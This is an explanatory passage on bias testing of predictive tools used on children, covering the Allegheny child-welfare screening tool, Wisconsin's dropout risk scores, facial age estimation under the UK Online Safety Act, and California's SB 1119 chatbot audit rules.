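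| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners without the tool | 49% | 38% | 11 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 51% | 43% | 8 points |
| Tool alone, high-risk cases only | 40% | 20% | 20 points |

These figures are invented, but the gaps are close to the real ones. In the example, the gap narrows because screeners investigate more White families, while investigating no fewer Black families than before. That is an improvement only if the extra visits protect children.

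In Allegheny County they probably did. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted two kinds of error, each as a share of all neglect reports:

| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not investigated, but a child removed within six months | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Investigated, but no allegation confirmed | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Unconfirmed investigations and missed removals both became rarer for Black and White children. Among abuse reports, which the tool does not affect, unconfirmed investigations became more common, so a general trend does not explain the improvement. But missed removals fell by 22% for White children and only 11% for Black children. Checking equalised odds requires true and false positive rates, and these figures are instead shares of all reports.

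There are other reasons for caution. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool under contract to the county. The overall gap in investigations narrowed sharply in the first year and then partly widened again, although the improvement lasted among high-risk reports. The high-risk default seems to have produced much of the benefit, so a county that shows its staff only a score may get a different result. The study also does not address the ACLU's objection to the inputs. A tool can be better than the practice it replaced and still be worse than a version without parents' jail records, which would be the less discriminatory alternative to test.

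*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a period when a technical fault caused the tool to produce some wrong scores, and found that screeners were less likely to follow those scores. It also found that screeners' willingness to follow the tool did not differ by race in a way that would have made existing disparities worse.

The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 6007* (2026) proposed that a state research institute assess whether the child-welfare agency's screening tools affect outcomes. The bill covers screening tools whether or not they use AI.

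### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a dropout risk score for every pupil in grades 6 to 9. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the system, which used more than 40 facts about each pupil. Todd Feathers reported in The Markup in 2023 that these included race. Nearly three quarters of the system's predictions that a pupil would not graduate on time were wrong. The department's own analysis found that the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for White pupils, and 18 points higher for Hispanic pupils than for White pupils.

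The false alarm rate here appears to be the false positive rate, the share of on-time graduates who were flagged. If so, different base rates could explain much of the gap. Suppose 20% of one group and 5% of another fail to graduate on time. In both groups, the system flags 60% of those pupils, and a quarter of its warnings are right. By Chouldechova's identity, it would then wrongly label as "high risk" 45% of the first group's on-time graduates and 9% of the second's, even though its warnings are equally reliable for both groups.

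How much that matters depends on what teachers do with the label. A false alarm does the pupil little harm if it brings extra tutoring, but it could hurt the pupil if it lowers a teacher's expectations. Wisconsin gave schools no instructions for acting on the scores and did not systematically record how schools used them, so nobody can say which was more common.

In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues examined whether the scores helped. They found that the system ranked pupils accurately by risk. It may have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but the data were also consistent with no benefit.

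They also questioned whether schools needed individual scores. Dropping out is concentrated in particular schools and districts, so the state could pick those schools and offer help to everyone in them. They argue that this would direct help as efficiently as individual scores, even if the scores were highly accurate and the help worked. It would also avoid labelling any child. The state would still spend money on some pupils who would have graduated anyway, and it would miss struggling pupils in successful schools.

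American schools that take federal money may not discriminate by race under Title VI, by sex under Title IX, by disability under Section 504 or by age under the Age Discrimination Act of 1975. The ADA also bars disability discrimination in public schools. None of these laws expressly requires a school to test a model for bias. The Education Department's Title VI regulations stopped covering disparate impact in July 2026, so a racial gap in a model's false alarms would not by itself be enough for a federal race discrimination complaint.

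Pupils can still sue for disparate treatment if a model uses race as an input. A state could reply that it used race to find children who needed help, but the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious college admissions makes that defence difficult. *A.J.T. v. Osseo Area Schools* (2025) made it somewhat easier for pupils with disabilities to sue, because the Supreme Court held that they need not prove "bad faith or gross misjudgment" by a school. Pupils in the EU will have a more direct safeguard from December 2027, when the EU's bias-testing duties start for systems that admit, grade or monitor students.

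### Age checks

The UK's Online Safety Act requires websites with pornography, and some websites with other content harmful to children, to use "highly effective" age checks. In *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act*, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, accepts several methods, including facial age estimation, in which software guesses a person's age from a photograph. Ofcom requires any method to be technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair. According to the law firm Bristows (2026), accuracy is about how a method performs in laboratory conditions, robustness is about how it performs in real ones, and reliability is about whether it gives similar results for similar inputs.

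A fair age assurance method avoids or minimises bias and discriminatory outcomes. Ofcom expects providers to train and test AI-based methods on diverse data, but it does not say how large a difference between groups is acceptable. PC Gamer made the same complaint about all four of the criteria when Ofcom and the privacy regulator issued a joint statement. In its *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties*, Ofcom also tells pornography sites to consider offering another method if one works well only for some users.

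The best public evidence on facial age estimation comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government laboratory. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), a report that NIST keeps updating, describes tests of software on about 11 million photographs from government files. Accuracy depends strongly on the algorithm, the image quality, and the person's sex, age and region of birth. In NIST's first results, errors were almost always larger for women than for men.

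The next table gives the average error in years for people aged 18 to 24, as of August 2025. The immigration applicants came from all over the world.

| Algorithm | US arrest photos | Border crossings | Immigration applications | Visa applications in Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovatrics (second version) | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Idemia (first version) | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Incode (second version) | 2.5 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
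| Jumio | 2.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 4.3 |

The photo collections differ in population and picture quality, so these figures do not isolate the effect of region. They do show that a vendor's average may not hold for a website's own users. One algorithm was wrong by an average of 2.8 years for arrest photos and 10.5 years for Mexican visa photos. Jumio's algorithm also failed to give an estimate for 4.3% of the border photos, and anyone it fails on has to prove their age another way.

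Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average errors and gaps between demographic groups were shrinking among the newest age-estimation algorithms in NIST's May 2026 results. NIST also tested a "Challenge 25" rule, under which a website asks for further proof of age from anyone who looks younger than 25. The best algorithm wrongly passed 1.7% of under-age people in that test.

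Hanaoka and colleagues warn that average error is the wrong measure for an age check, because it does not show how often the software judges a child to be much older than they are. This matters for fairness. Suppose a website applies Challenge 25 to three groups, and the software's errors for each group follow a bell curve. The software is right on average for group A, with a standard deviation of 3 years. It overestimates group B's ages by 2 years on average, with the same standard deviation. It is right on average for group C, but with a standard deviation of 5 years.

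| | Average error | 17-year-olds admitted | 30-year-olds stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2.4 years | 0.4% | 5% |
| Group B | 2.9 years | 2.3% | 1% |
| Group C | 4.0 years | 5.5% | 16% |

Group B's average error is only half a year larger than group A's, but the website admits six times as many 17-year-olds from group B as from group A. Group B's adults also get in more easily, so a test of adults alone would show the software favouring group B. Group C's children and adults are both worse off, because more of the children see harmful material and more of the adults must produce a document or credit card.

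Testers should apply equalised odds at each age separately. NIST does this by reporting, for example, the share of 17-year-olds whom the software judges to be at least 25. If a tester pooled everyone under 18, a group with many 17-year-olds would show a higher false positive rate than a group with many 12-year-olds, even if the software treated both groups alike.

Setting a separate threshold for each group would treat people differently because of their ethnicity. Raising the threshold for everyone protects more children but stops more adults. In the example, raising it to 27 would admit only 2.3% of group C's 17-year-olds but stop 27% of the group's 30-year-olds. Better software avoids this trade-off, as does a second way to prove age that people without a passport or bank account can use.

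### What is different about children

A young child cannot meaningfully consent to giving her ethnicity for a bias test, so a parent usually decides for her. In child protection, the parent is often under investigation, so the parent's interests may conflict with the child's. An outside party, such as a court or an independent children's advocate, is better placed to judge whether a test's benefits justify using the data.

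Many of the records used to score a child are also about other people. In Allegheny County, a father's time in jail can raise his daughter's score, though she has no control over it. Testers therefore have to decide whose group membership to use. For example, comparing disabled and non-disabled children would not show whether a tool gives high scores to children whose mothers have a disability. Mixed-race families raise a similar problem. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a report as Black if it involved at least one Black child, and excluded the roughly 6% of reports that involved neither Black nor White children.

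Fairness tests often exclude small groups because serious outcomes are rare. About 5% of neglect reports in Allegheny County led to a removal within three months. At that rate, a group with 200 reports would have about 11 removals, and the 95% confidence interval for its removal rate would be roughly 2% to 9%. A county could not tell from those figures whether the group's rate was half or nearly double the average.

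Age is a protected characteristic in some laws and a legitimate reason for different treatment in many decisions about children. A baby faces different dangers from a teenager, so a child-protection tool that ignored age would be worse. Britain's Equality Act does not protect under-18s from age discrimination in services, so a 15-year-old cannot use it to challenge an age limit on a website. She could still complain if the website's age check worked less well for her because of her race or disability. The photographs NIST uses to test age-estimation software are labelled with age and sometimes sex and country of birth, but not disability, so the tests cannot show how well the software works for people whose medical conditions affect their faces.

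### Do new laws on children's AI products require bias audits?

California's main new law, SB 1119, does not require bias testing, at least not as a separate duty. Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It covers companion chatbots, which converse with users in a human-like way. The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after using ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026).

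*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires a company, from 1 July 2027, to assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot. The assessment must summarise any evaluation of each "covered harm", one of which is discrimination that violates state or federal law. An independent auditor must later check whether the company has complied with SB 1119. The audit therefore covers discrimination, but the law does not require the company or the auditor to compare results between groups of children.

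That omission could matter. Suppose a chatbot recognises most signs of suicidal thinking in standard English but misses many when a child writes in African American English. An auditor could confirm that the company has a crisis protocol and has tested it, without learning that it works much less well for some children. A company could find out by running paired tests, giving the chatbot the same message in different dialects.

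The first audit is also not due until 1 January 2029, or before release for chatbots launched after that date, and further audits follow every two years. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The public will see only a high-level summary, though the attorney general can request the full report with cause. The law contains two versions of the audit section, and another bill, AB 1405, determines which applies. Both versions require an independent audit but mention no bias measure.

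*Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker kept by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, lists bills in states such as Tennessee, Utah and Virginia that would restrict manipulative features, protect minors from extreme harm or require a child safety plan.
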